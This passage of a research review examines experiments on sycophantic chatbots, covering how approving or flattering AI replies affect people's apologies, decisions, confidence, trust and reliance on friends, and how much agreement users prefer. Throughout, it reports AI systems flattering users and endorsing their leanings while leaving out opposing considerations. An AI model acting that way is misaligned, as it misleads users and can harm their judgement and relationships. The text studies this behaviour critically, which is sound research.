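All three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared an approving AI with a disapproving one, and none had a no-chat control group, so the one-point gap in the live chats could be due to approval, criticism or both. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The experiment on thirty decisions, described next, included people who didn't talk to an AI.

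An analysis of the live chats suggests why the two chatbots might have had different effects. The approving chatbot mentioned the other person less often, and fewer than 10 per cent of its replies raised that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may focus users on themselves and make them less willing to repair the relationship. If so, the chatbot could have had this effect without acting as an ally, because users might decide not to apologise when the conversation gives them little reason to think about the person they hurt.

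The analysis was exploratory, and the instructions may explain much of the difference. A chatbot told to treat an action as unacceptable will naturally talk about the people the action affected. Mentioning the other person also isn't enough to make users contrite. In the pregnancy vignette, the approving reply said it was normal for the sister-in-law to feel upset, but then told the writer not to feel guilty. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to vary how much an approving chatbot says about the other person.

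A later experiment casts more doubt on it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an approving AI with a neutral one whose replies went through a second step to remove any validating language. Among 1,099 people, a single conversation with the approving AI did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

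The two findings are compatible if criticism makes people think more about the other person and approval doesn't change how much they do so. In that case, the disapproving chatbot accounts for part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Approval could still discourage apologies in another way, for instance by making them seem unnecessary.

The experiments also measured intentions, not later behaviour. The closest measure of behaviour was the message to the other person, in which 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50 per cent after approval. But the messages were unsent and concerned imagined disputes, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which invited them to repeat the verdict they had just read. The researchers report no follow-up on whether the live-chat participants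 apologised to anyone.

### Whether the chatbot acted as an ally

The vignette participants never learned what the forum had decided, so the approving chatbot was not helping them resist a majority, as Asch's partner did. They knew only about the people in the story, and in three of the four vignettes the opposition was mainly one upset relative or parent, whereas Asch's students rarely needed help against a single opponent.

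The vignette closest to Asch's experiments is about a 15-year-old who told her mother that her aunt was "the one who actually raised me". Her mother's whole family blames her for it, but her father and aunt already support her, so the chatbot would be her third ally. In the live chats, the other person had usually been hurt or annoyed, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how many people had taken that person's side.

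Participants may simply have followed advice, as Krügel and colleagues' participants did in the footbridge dilemma, where there was no majority to resist. The ally account makes a more specific prediction, which is that a chatbot's support should matter more when other people disagree with the user. If R is how far someone feels in the right, the additional effect of having an ally is

(R with crowd and AI − R with crowd only) − (R with AI only − R with neither).

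This should be positive if the chatbot acts as an ally, and about zero if it persuades people equally well whether or not a crowd is against them. Measuring it would require four groups. Some participants would see the forum's verdict and others wouldn't, and half of each would then talk to an approving chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' vignette experiments included only the group that received the AI's approval without seeing the forum's verdict.

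## Thirty decisions: experts' forecasts and the measured effect

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, unlike the ones on quarrels, included people who decided without talking to a chatbot. It also measured choices instead of opinions, and 24 of its 30 tasks could affect real payments.

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed ten tasks, drawn at random from the 30. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between savings and shares, forecasting a company's earnings, and deciding whether to cooperate with a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from an existing collection by Enke and colleagues, so they couldn't pick tasks likely to produce a particular result.

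Each participant did three tasks without a chat, three after talking to a baseline chatbot, and three after talking to a more sycophantic one. The condition for the tenth task was random, as was the order of the tasks and conditions.

### One task from start to finish

In the dictator game, a standard economic test of generosity, one person divides some money between themselves and another person, who has no say.

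1. Participants read that they had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger in the study. The experimenters would double whatever they sent, but there was a 10 per cent chance that the doubled money would be lost.
2. They answered two comprehension questions, such as how likely the money was to be lost.
3. They said whether they were leaning towards "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount".
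4. In the no-chat condition they went straight to the decision. Otherwise they saw a ready-made opening message that described the task and stated their leaning. They could edit it before sending, and then chatted for between two and a half and four minutes.
5. They chose an amount on a slider from $0 to $3.
6. They rated how certain they were that their best choice lay within 10 cents of that amount, and how certain they were that it lay on their side of $1.50.
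7. They guessed what share of the other participants had sent more than $1.50. A guess within five percentage points could earn them 25 cents.

At the end of the study, the experimenters picked one of each participant's tasks at random and carried out the decision, so someone who sent $2 might actually lose it.

Both chatbots had instructions to chat in a friendly way and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic one also had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. About half the chats with each chatbot used GPT-4o, and the rest used GPT-5.2.

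### How one-sided the chatbots were

Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might come up, sorted by the choice they favoured. In the dictator game, for example, the doubling is a reason to send more and the risk of loss is a reason to send less. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 then read every conversation and noted which considerations the chatbot had raised. It agreed with human raters 79 per cent of the time, more often than the raters agreed with each other (73 per cent).

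On average, 62 per cent of the considerations that the baseline chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic version. The baseline chatbot also agreed more than it disagreed, and flattered more than it criticised, in all 30 tasks. It was sycophantic by each of these measures, though nearly two in five of its considerations opposed the participant's leaning.

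In two of the published transcripts, the participants were leaning towards putting little into a group fund. The baseline chatbot told one participant that holding back was tempting but that everyone would end up with less if they all did it, and later suggested contributing 40 to 50 per cent as a middle way. That participant contributed $1.61 out of $3. The more sycophantic chatbot encouraged the other participant to trust their instincts, and they contributed nothing.

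### The effect on choices

For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann called one direction "up", such as sending a substantial amount, and the other "down". They defined polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned up and people who had leaned down. The effect of a chat is the change in that gap:

ΔP = (U_chat − D_chat) − (U_no chat − D_no chat)

Here U is the average choice of people who leaned up, and D is the average for people who leaned down. Suppose that without a chat, people who leaned towards generosity sent $1.80 on average and the others sent $0.60, a gap of $1.20. If the averages after a chat were $1.70 and $0.70, the gap would be $1.00 and ΔP would be −$0.20. To compare tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices for that task in the no-chat group.

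The baseline chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.28. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the chatbot removed about a fifth of it. The two sides moved towards each other by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap changed by −0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

That second average combines different results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. After adjusting for task and person, the more sycophantic version of GPT-4o still reduced the gap by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas GPT-5.2 with the same instruction increased it by 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

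The baseline chatbot brought people's choices closer together, while the more sycophantic one left them about where they would have been without a chat. As a result, choices were 0.18 standard deviations further apart after the more sycophantic chatbot than after the baseline one. Without the no-chat group, this difference would have looked like evidence that sycophancy drives people to extremes. The gap Cheng and colleagues found between approval and disapproval could have a similar explanation.

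The baseline chatbot's estimated effect was depolarising in 25 of the 30 tasks, and at least marginally significant in ten of those. The only marginally significant polarising effect was on how much people would pay for coffee. With 30 tasks and a 10 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results.

The abstract reports depolarisation in both moral and non-moral tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish it for moral tasks. The estimate for those was −0.07, with an interval from about −0.21 to 0.07, which includes zero, though it also didn't differ significantly from the estimate of −0.16 for non-moral tasks.

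Three tasks also exaggerate the average, because they offered only two options. Someone who leans towards cooperating already picks that option and can't move further towards it after a chat, so every change of mind narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with how certain people were of them, the adjusted estimate fell from −0.21 to −0.13. It remained clearly significant, but about a third of the original estimate had depended on how they treated these three of the 30 tasks.

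### What 249 experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, recruited through professional mailing lists. The researchers read short descriptions of the tasks and of a chatbot similar in style to ChatGPT. About 85 per cent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic.

The experts then forecast the AI's effect on polarisation, assuming it was sycophantic. Eighty-two per cent predicted that it would increase polarisation, and the share was similar among senior and junior researchers and across fields. Only 10 per cent predicted a depolarising effect at least as large as the measured one, which was −0.13 for this comparison.

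Most of the experts who correctly predicted the direction of the effect had a different explanation for it. About one expert in ten expected sycophancy to backfire, so that a more sycophantic chatbot would depolarise people more. Only six of the 249 (2.4 per cent) predicted both that the chatbot would depolarise choices and that sycophancy would work against this.

The experts erred more on the direction of the effect than on its size. The 110 who went on to make forecasts for individual tasks predicted an average effect of only +0.08 standard deviations. Some may have imagined a more one-sided chatbot than the baseline, since the survey asked them to assume sycophancy without saying how much. But the average forecast was slightly too high even for the more sycophantic version, whose effect by the same measure was about zero, with an interval that reached only 0.07.

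### No sense of consensus

The participants' guesses about other people are this experiment's closest measure of social proof. If a chatbot's agreement makes an opinion seem widely shared, then after a chat, people inclined to send a lot should have expected others to be more generous, and people inclined to send little should have expected others to be less generous.

The table shows each chatbot's effect on these guesses and on confidence, accuracy and certainty. Effects are in standard deviations relative to no chat, adjusted for differences between tasks and people.

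| Outcome | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in beliefs about what others chose | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gap in confidence that the best choice was "up" | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, objective tasks | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty, objective tasks | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

Without a chat, people tended to expect others to make the choice they were leaning towards themselves. The baseline chatbot reduced this tendency by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people found the chat informative about others' choices. However, without the adjustments the estimate is −0.07 and only marginally significant. People may also have revised their own choice first and then assumed others would choose similarly.

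The more sycophantic chatbot is a stronger test of social proof because it agreed more. It didn't make people think that others were on their side either, but it did make them more confident that the right choice lay in the direction of their first leaning. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* (Itzchakov and DeMarree, 2022) reviews research in which people felt more sure that their attitude was correct after hearing that a majority shared it. The chatbot seems to have raised people's confidence without leading them to believe that a majority agreed with them.

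### Accuracy and certainty

Seven of the tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. The baseline chatbot reduced the average error on these tasks by 0.12 standard deviations and made people more certain of their answers. The prediction that agreement raises confidence but not accuracy therefore failed for an ordinary chatbot, presumably because it offered help as well as agreement.

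The prediction fits the effect of additional sycophancy better. In tasks without a correct answer, people were significantly more certain after using the more sycophantic chatbot than after using the baseline one. In tasks with a correct answer, the added sycophancy did not make people more accurate and may have made them less accurate, although the evidence for this is weak.

This undermines one of Conlon and Schwardmann's arguments. They treat higher certainty as a sign that people learned something useful, and even count it as an improvement when a decision has no correct answer. But the chatbot with the more one-sided arguments raised certainty more, and Heath and Gonzalez found that people grow more confident when they build a case alone. The smaller errors are much better evidence of learning.

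### Why the choices moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred explanation is that the information in the baseline chats outweighed the agreement. Someone who leans towards sending money has probably already thought of the reasons for sending it. A reason against it is more likely to be new, so it may change the decision more than several supporting reasons would.

The differences between tasks fit this account. For every additional percentage point of supporting considerations, ΔP was about 0.011 standard deviations higher. The 15-point difference between the two chatbots would correspond to a change of about 0.17, close to the measured 0.18. The same conversations produced both figures, so this isn't an independent check. Participants also influenced what the chatbot said, but the pattern remained when Conlon and Schwardmann rated only its replies to the ready-made opening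 messages.

People who had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and so probably had more to learn, also converged more than the rest (by 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.19), but that difference could be due to chance.

People may also discount flattery. If they ignored the chatbot's approval but listened to its objections, even a sycophantic chatbot would pull them back towards the middle. People who used AI at least weekly were depolarised more than others, by 0.26 standard deviations compared with 0.10, perhaps because experience had taught them to discount praise. But they also found the chats more useful, so they may just have taken more from them. People who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI reacted no differently from those who didn't. And people can't have discounted flattery completely, because the instruction to be more sycophantic changed their choices.

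The backfire explanation, popular among the experts who expected depolarisation, has some precedent in research on people. Itzchakov and DeMarree describe a technique called paradoxical thinking, in which someone responds to a person's extreme opinion with an exaggerated version of it, and the person may then moderate their view. If the chatbots had worked this way, the more sycophantic one should have depolarised people more, but it depolarised them less. Its replies may not have been exaggerated enough to have this effect.

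Extra thinking time is harder to rule out as an explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann reject it because tasks with longer deliberation showed no more depolarisation, and because what the chatbot said made a difference. Both kinds of chat lasted three minutes on average, so time can't explain why their effects differed. It could still explain part of the difference between the baseline chat and no chat. Perhaps three minutes of thought brings people's choices together, and the more sycophantic chatbot cancelled this effect by encouraging them. Testing this would have required another group that spent three minutes writing about the decision without a chatbot.

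Errors became smaller, which suggests that the gap did not narrow because of careless or random answers. Such answers could narrow the gap by scattering people who had started near the ends of the scale, but they would also have made errors larger.

### Does validation open people's minds?

Some psychologists have argued that people become more open to opposing views when they feel valued or understood. If they are right, the baseline chatbot's friendliness might have made its objections more persuasive.

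Self-affirmation theory, one version of the idea, holds that people resist unwelcome evidence partly to protect their sense of being good and capable, and resist less after a reminder of something else they value about themselves. In *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007) asked people to write about a time they had either lived up to an important value or failed to, then had them read a report critical of American foreign policy. The experimenter wore either an American flag pin, to draw attention to national identity, or a white lab coat, to draw attention to rationality.

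In three of the four combinations, patriotic participants rated the report more negatively than unpatriotic ones. The difference disappeared among people who had affirmed a value and met the experimenter with the flag pin. The evidence for this pattern was modest (p = 0.04), but three other studies by the same team also found that affirmation helped only when people's identity or convictions were prominent.

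Later results have been disappointing. Eight research teams ran 11 experiments on self-affirmation and political topics, including conspiracy beliefs and hostility between parties. On outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the average additional effect on the people affirmation should have helped most was 0.00, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.011 to 0.006. The experiments weren't exact repetitions of the earlier ones, so affirmation could still work under narrower conditions.

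Research on listening has a similar record. According to Itzchakov and DeMarree, people who talk to an attentive, non-judgemental listener tend to see both sides of an issue and report less extreme attitudes. Much of that evidence comes from Itzchakov's own group. In *Listening to understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) proposed that good listening during disagreements makes speakers more comfortable and so makes their attitudes less polarised. But in *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025) found that good listening made speakers more open to their political opponents without changing their political attitudes.

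*Listen for a change?* reports a field experiment in which trained canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The experiment separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively to the participant's opinions. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the effects remained five weeks later. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and think more about the issue, but the story was equally persuasive without it.

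Conlon and Schwardmann's results give little support to the idea that validation makes people more willing to move away from their first leaning. Comparing the chatbots doesn't isolate the effect of validation, because the more sycophantic one also offered fewer opposing considerations. But among conversations with similar shares of supporting considerations, people still made choices further in the direction of their leaning when the chatbot agreed more. Flattery had a weaker and less consistent association with choices.

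This doesn't refute the research on people, which mostly concerns affirmation and listening rather than agreement. An affirmation supports a person's worth in an area unrelated to the dispute, and a good listener can accept a speaker without endorsing what he says. The chatbots endorsed the choice each person was leaning toward. People also have little reason to feel defensive about how many gallons of cola to produce, so validation may have had no defensiveness to reduce.

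### Short chats about small sums

The conversations were much shorter than many real ones, and each was about a decision participants had first seen only minutes earlier. The typical prize was about $3, and nobody had a reputation, a relationship or a long-held belief at stake. The experiment measured each choice only once, right after the chat.

The ready-made opening messages probably made the chatbots more balanced than they would be in ordinary use. Participants left them unchanged in about 86 per cent of chats. Each message described the decision neutrally and added one sentence about which way the participant was leaning. Someone who asks for advice about lending his brother money will usually write his own account, and may leave out the two earlier loans. The chatbot would then have less to base an objection on.

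Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. About two thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, so the baseline wasn't unusually restrained. On average, each model's first replies gave more supporting than opposing considerations. This makes it more likely that the result applies to other chatbots, at least for decisions like these.

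### Why other studies found hardening

Much of the apparent conflict with earlier studies comes from differences in the chatbots. Rathje and colleagues found more extreme political attitudes after chats with models instructed to agree, but no significant effect from unmodified models. Conlon and Schwardmann's stronger instruction also made their chatbot less depolarising and raised people's confidence in their leaning, but it didn't push their choices beyond those of the no-chat group.

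The results of the number puzzle point to the same cause. Batista and Griffiths argue that sycophancy does harm by leaving out conflicting data, as their confirming chatbot always did. The baseline chatbot in the 30 tasks favoured the user's side but usually mentioned something on the other side. One good objection can change a decision about a lottery ticket, even when it comes with many compliments.

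The topic probably matters as well. On a familiar issue such as gun control, an opposing argument from a chatbot may add little to what people have already heard, whereas in an unfamiliar task they may not have thought of it. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could have stronger polarising effects where a person's identity or self-image is at stake. Their experiment doesn't show where these stronger effects begin, because none of the 30 tasks asked people to decide whether they had been wrong about someone they knew.

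## Whether people seek out chatbots that agree with them

An agreeable chatbot can influence people only if they use it. The sixth prediction was that they will keep using it, because people favour company and information that confirm what they already think. Psychologists have long tested this preference by letting people choose what to read and by flattering them.

### Choosing what to read

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies of selective exposure, with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people gave an opinion or made a decision, then chose articles from a list. Half the titles supported their position and half contradicted it. On average, people preferred supporting information by d = 0.36.

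Hart and colleagues convert a choice between two articles into d by dividing the natural logarithm of the odds by 1.81. A d of 0.36 therefore means odds of e^(0.36 × 1.81), or about 1.9 to 1, so people would pick the supporting article 66 per cent of the time. This fits what Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau, that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three. Frimer (2017) gives the meta-analysis's figure for political issues as 0.46, or about 70 per cent.

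The preference for supporting information was stronger when the issue involved people's values, when they felt committed to their view and when they were closed-minded. It was weaker when they felt confident or had just received support. In a 1981 experiment by Dieter Frey, people decided whether to extend a store manager's contract. Those who then had to read arguments against their decision preferred supporting information more strongly than those who had to read arguments for it. A user whose family has just criticised him should therefore want to find someone who agrees, but a chatbot's support might make him more willing to hear the other side.

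People instead preferred opposing information when it helped them reach a goal. Someone preparing for a debate, for instance, wants to know what his opponent will say. A tenant about to negotiate with his landlord likewise has good reason to ask a chatbot for the landlord's best arguments.

In most of these studies, people could see which articles agreed with them. In an early review of such experiments, Freedman and Sears (1965) found little sign that people preferred agreement, but thought that in everyday life people mostly meet information they agree with because it surrounds them. A chatbot that agrees by default likewise gives users support they didn't look for.

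### Flattery between people

Ingratiation means trying to win someone's favour, for instance by praising or agreeing with them. The Japanese paper *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, on how a computer's messages affect users' moods and choices, summarises research finding that flattery from another person improves people's mood even when they know it is false. It also raises their self-esteem and makes them like the flatterer, but not if the flatterer obviously wants to be liked. Randall Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis also found that ingratiation works less well when the motive is obvious. A chatbot has no such motive, so its praise may arouse less suspicion.

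The psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory predicts instead that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. Someone who thinks he writes badly may trust a reader who agrees with him over one who calls him gifted. For people who think well of themselves, flattery usually confirms what they already believe, so researchers would have to study people with a low opinion of themselves to tell whether flattery or confirmation attracts users to a chatbot.

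### Praise from a computer

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether flattery works when it comes from a computer. The 41 participants each thought of an animal, and a computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each received sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback from the computer. Those who received insincere praise reacted more positively than those who received generic feedback. But with about 14 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

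Nass's book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* describes a similar result. One computer gave random feedback, and the researchers told participants that it could not evaluate them. Participants still liked it as much as a computer that gave accurate feedback, and thought it was just as smart. Its praise also improved their opinion of their own performance.

A related finding by Nass's group has failed to replicate. In a 1994 experiment, a computer taught people facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the computer either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if people were more polite when answering on the computer they were rating. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people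 instead of 20, and both averages were 5.7.

The original study's t statistic implies an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations. The replication's 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.37 to 0.31, which rules out an effect near that size but not a small politeness effect. Heyselaar also notes that participants may have assumed the two computers shared data online and so been polite to both.

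The failed replication counts against Nass and Moon's theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers. *One size fits all?* also found that people didn't treat robots as considerately as they treat other people, even after researchers adapted the task to robots. But neither result is much evidence about flattery. Being polite to a computer makes sense only if it has feelings to hurt, but people can enjoy its praise without believing it has feelings, because the praise is about them.

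Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. She cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable with each conversation. If she is right, the appeal of an agreeable chatbot might fade with use.

### Approval, trust and compliments

In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal disputes, people preferred the approving AI. In the live chats, they rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale than others rated the disapproving AI's. They were also 0.61 points more willing to use it again, and trusted its competence and morals more. Judging by the reported percentage changes, willingness to return averaged about 5.3 after approval and 4.7 after disapproval, so even people who had heard eight rounds of criticism were, on average, slightly inclined to come back.

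Approval helped less when the AI's tone was friendly. In the first vignette experiment, approval in a plain style raised willingness to return by 0.83 points and trust in the AI's morals by 0.61. The regression coefficients imply that in a friendly style, approval raised willingness to return by about 0.26 points and moral trust hardly at all. The statistical evidence for this difference is modest. One possible reason is that warmth and approval together look like an attempt to please.

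In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a GPT-4o chatbot for about six minutes. Every version of the chatbot began with a balanced overview. Some versions then adopted the user's view, while others kept presenting both sides. Within each group, some versions praised the user and others kept a neutral tone. The table shows how authentic participants found each version on a seven-point scale.

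| Tone | Adopted the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Sun and Wang found that people saw a chatbot's agreement as less authentic than a balanced response when it came with compliments, but more authentic when it didn't. In their statistical model, these differences in authenticity carried over to trust. They warn that agreement in a neutral tone could therefore lead people to trust a chatbot too much.

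The result is tentative. The contrast between the two rows is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the standard errors imply that neither row's difference would be significant on its own. Participants also barely noticed the compliments, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Compliments also helped by making the chatbot feel more like a social partner, which was associated with higher trust.

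People may also lose trust in a chatbot when they can see that it is wrong. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 people in which a model agreed with some participants even when this meant giving incorrect answers. Those participants relied on it only 58 per cent of the time and trusted it less by the end, while trust rose in the comparison group.

### When more agreement stops being welcome

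Conlon and Schwardmann's participants didn't want more agreement than they were already getting. After each chat in the experiment on thirty decisions, they rated the chat for usefulness and enjoyment and said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a future task. This choice could count for only one participant in a hundred, so they had little incentive to answer carefully.

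The more sycophantic chatbot scored slightly lower on usefulness and enjoyment. About 65 per cent of answers favoured keeping the same chatbot, and the extra sycophancy lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference of borderline significance. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising the share by over five points.

Naveed and Fain tested a wider range of chatbots. People gave the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction to the chatbot told to prioritize accuracy, and rated the unmodified chatbot as highly as the agreeable ones. The table lists these findings with the others, putting the more agreeable chatbot first in each comparison.

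| Experiment | Comparison | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Approving and disapproving | Quality +0.46, willingness to return +0.61 (seven-point scales) |
| Naveed and Fain | Unmodified and accuracy-first | Satisfaction +0.64, trust +0.52 (five-point scales) |
| Naveed and Fain | Strongly agreeable and unmodified | None significant |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic and baseline | Usefulness −0.07, enjoyment −0.03 (five-point scales) |

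These results are compatible if liking peaks at a moderate level of agreement, which Conlon and Schwardmann call a "bliss point". Suppose that how much people like a chatbot, L, depends on how agreeable it is, s, and peaks at s\*:

L(s) = L(s\*) − b(s − s\*)²

Here b determines how fast liking falls on either side of the peak. For two chatbots, with s₂ more agreeable than s₁, the difference in liking is

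L(s₂) − L(s₁) = 2b(s₂ − s₁)(s\* − m),

where m is the midpoint between s₁ and s₂. People therefore prefer the more agreeable chatbot if the midpoint is below the peak, and the less agreeable one if it is above.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, 62 per cent of the considerations that one chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the other. Users preferred the first chatbot, which puts the share they like best below the midpoint of about 70 per cent. Nobody measured Cheng and colleagues' chatbots in this way, but suppose the figures would have been 10 per cent for the disapproving chatbot and 90 per cent for the approving one. Users preferred the approving chatbot, which would put the share they like best above the midpoint of 50 per cent. Any preferred share between 50 and 70 per cent would explain both results.

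The drop in Conlon and Schwardmann's ratings was so small that a plateau would fit nearly as well. The topic may also have made a difference. Someone describing a painful quarrel probably wants approval more than someone deciding how much of a product to make, so the peak could be higher for personal conflicts.

Results were similar when people chose directly between chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, none of them labelled. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeing one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. However, the neutral chatbot lacked validating language, so it was probably less agreeable than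 the chatbots people normally use.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or save the chat for a later decision. Participants wanted help more often with complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. They showed no tendency to ask for a chat when it would push them further toward their initial leaning.

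It is unclear whether people disliked the accuracy-first chatbot for disagreeing with them or for its tone. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both at once. The largest gap in ratings was for respect, at about 0.8 points, although the chatbot had instructions to be respectful. Participants still exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others.

In a second experiment, Naveed and Fain found no clear benefit or harm from agreement when people needed feedback on their work. In it, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the same four chatbots. People with the accuracy-first chatbot added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly.

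Researchers at MIT are running an experiment that varies tone and content separately. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* explains that they distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. They plan to measure how each affects people's reliance on AI and the quality of their decisions, accounting for how confident people were at the start. They also want to know whether the best level of sycophancy differs between users. For example, an unsure new employee might benefit from encouragement, while an experienced manager might trust a plainer chatbot more. The project has not yet reported results.

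### Three weeks of conversations

Most experiments on agreeable chatbots involve a single session. The paper by Ibrahim and colleagues includes one that lasted three weeks, along with shorter studies of what people want from AI and from each other.

In the first of these, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on. They considered emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more important when they imagined talking to someone close than to an AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64). Another 391 people then discussed such a situation with an agreeing or a neutral chatbot. The agreeing chatbot scored no higher on information, but it scored higher on emotional support and recognition of strengths (d = 0.54 and 0.73), which the first group had wanted more from someone close.

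The finding that human contact came to feel more effortful is based on a single chatbot conversation per person. After talking to either the agreeing or the neutral chatbot, 592 people imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot expected that making this person understand them would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18, p = 0.03). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). The study didn't measure whether the real conversations took place or were harder.

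In the three-week experiment, 1,364 Americans used an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, each with at least seven turns. The topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm.

People who used the agreeing chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral chatbot (d = 0.19). Users of the agreeing chatbot also reported less satisfaction with their social lives, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20), but they didn't spend significantly less time with other people.

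It is unclear whether the agreeing chatbot lowered people's social satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it, compared with using no AI, because chatbot users reported their satisfaction during the three weeks, while the group without a chatbot answered surveys only at the beginning and end. Ibrahim and colleagues had also registered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs a separate test.

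There was little sign that the chatbot's influence grew. The shift in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and persisted. People felt increasingly understood by the agreeing chatbot, and the increase was steeper than with the neutral one, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. This increase is the opposite of the fading appeal that Heyselaar describes. But people's certainty about their views stayed flat or fell slightly, and was not significantly higher than with the neutral chatbot.

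Three weeks of agreement from a chatbot also did not significantly increase people's tendency to rate themselves better than average (d = 0.06). Rathje and colleagues found such an increase after a single political conversation with an agreeing chatbot. The difference may come from the topics, the comparison groups or the time that passed before the final survey.

The experiment does not show whether the effect of agreement about one belief builds up over time. Participants chose from a list of 16 topics, and each conversation started afresh. Someone who discusses the same quarrel every evening with a chatbot that remembers their earlier conversations gets much more agreement on a single subject than these participants did.
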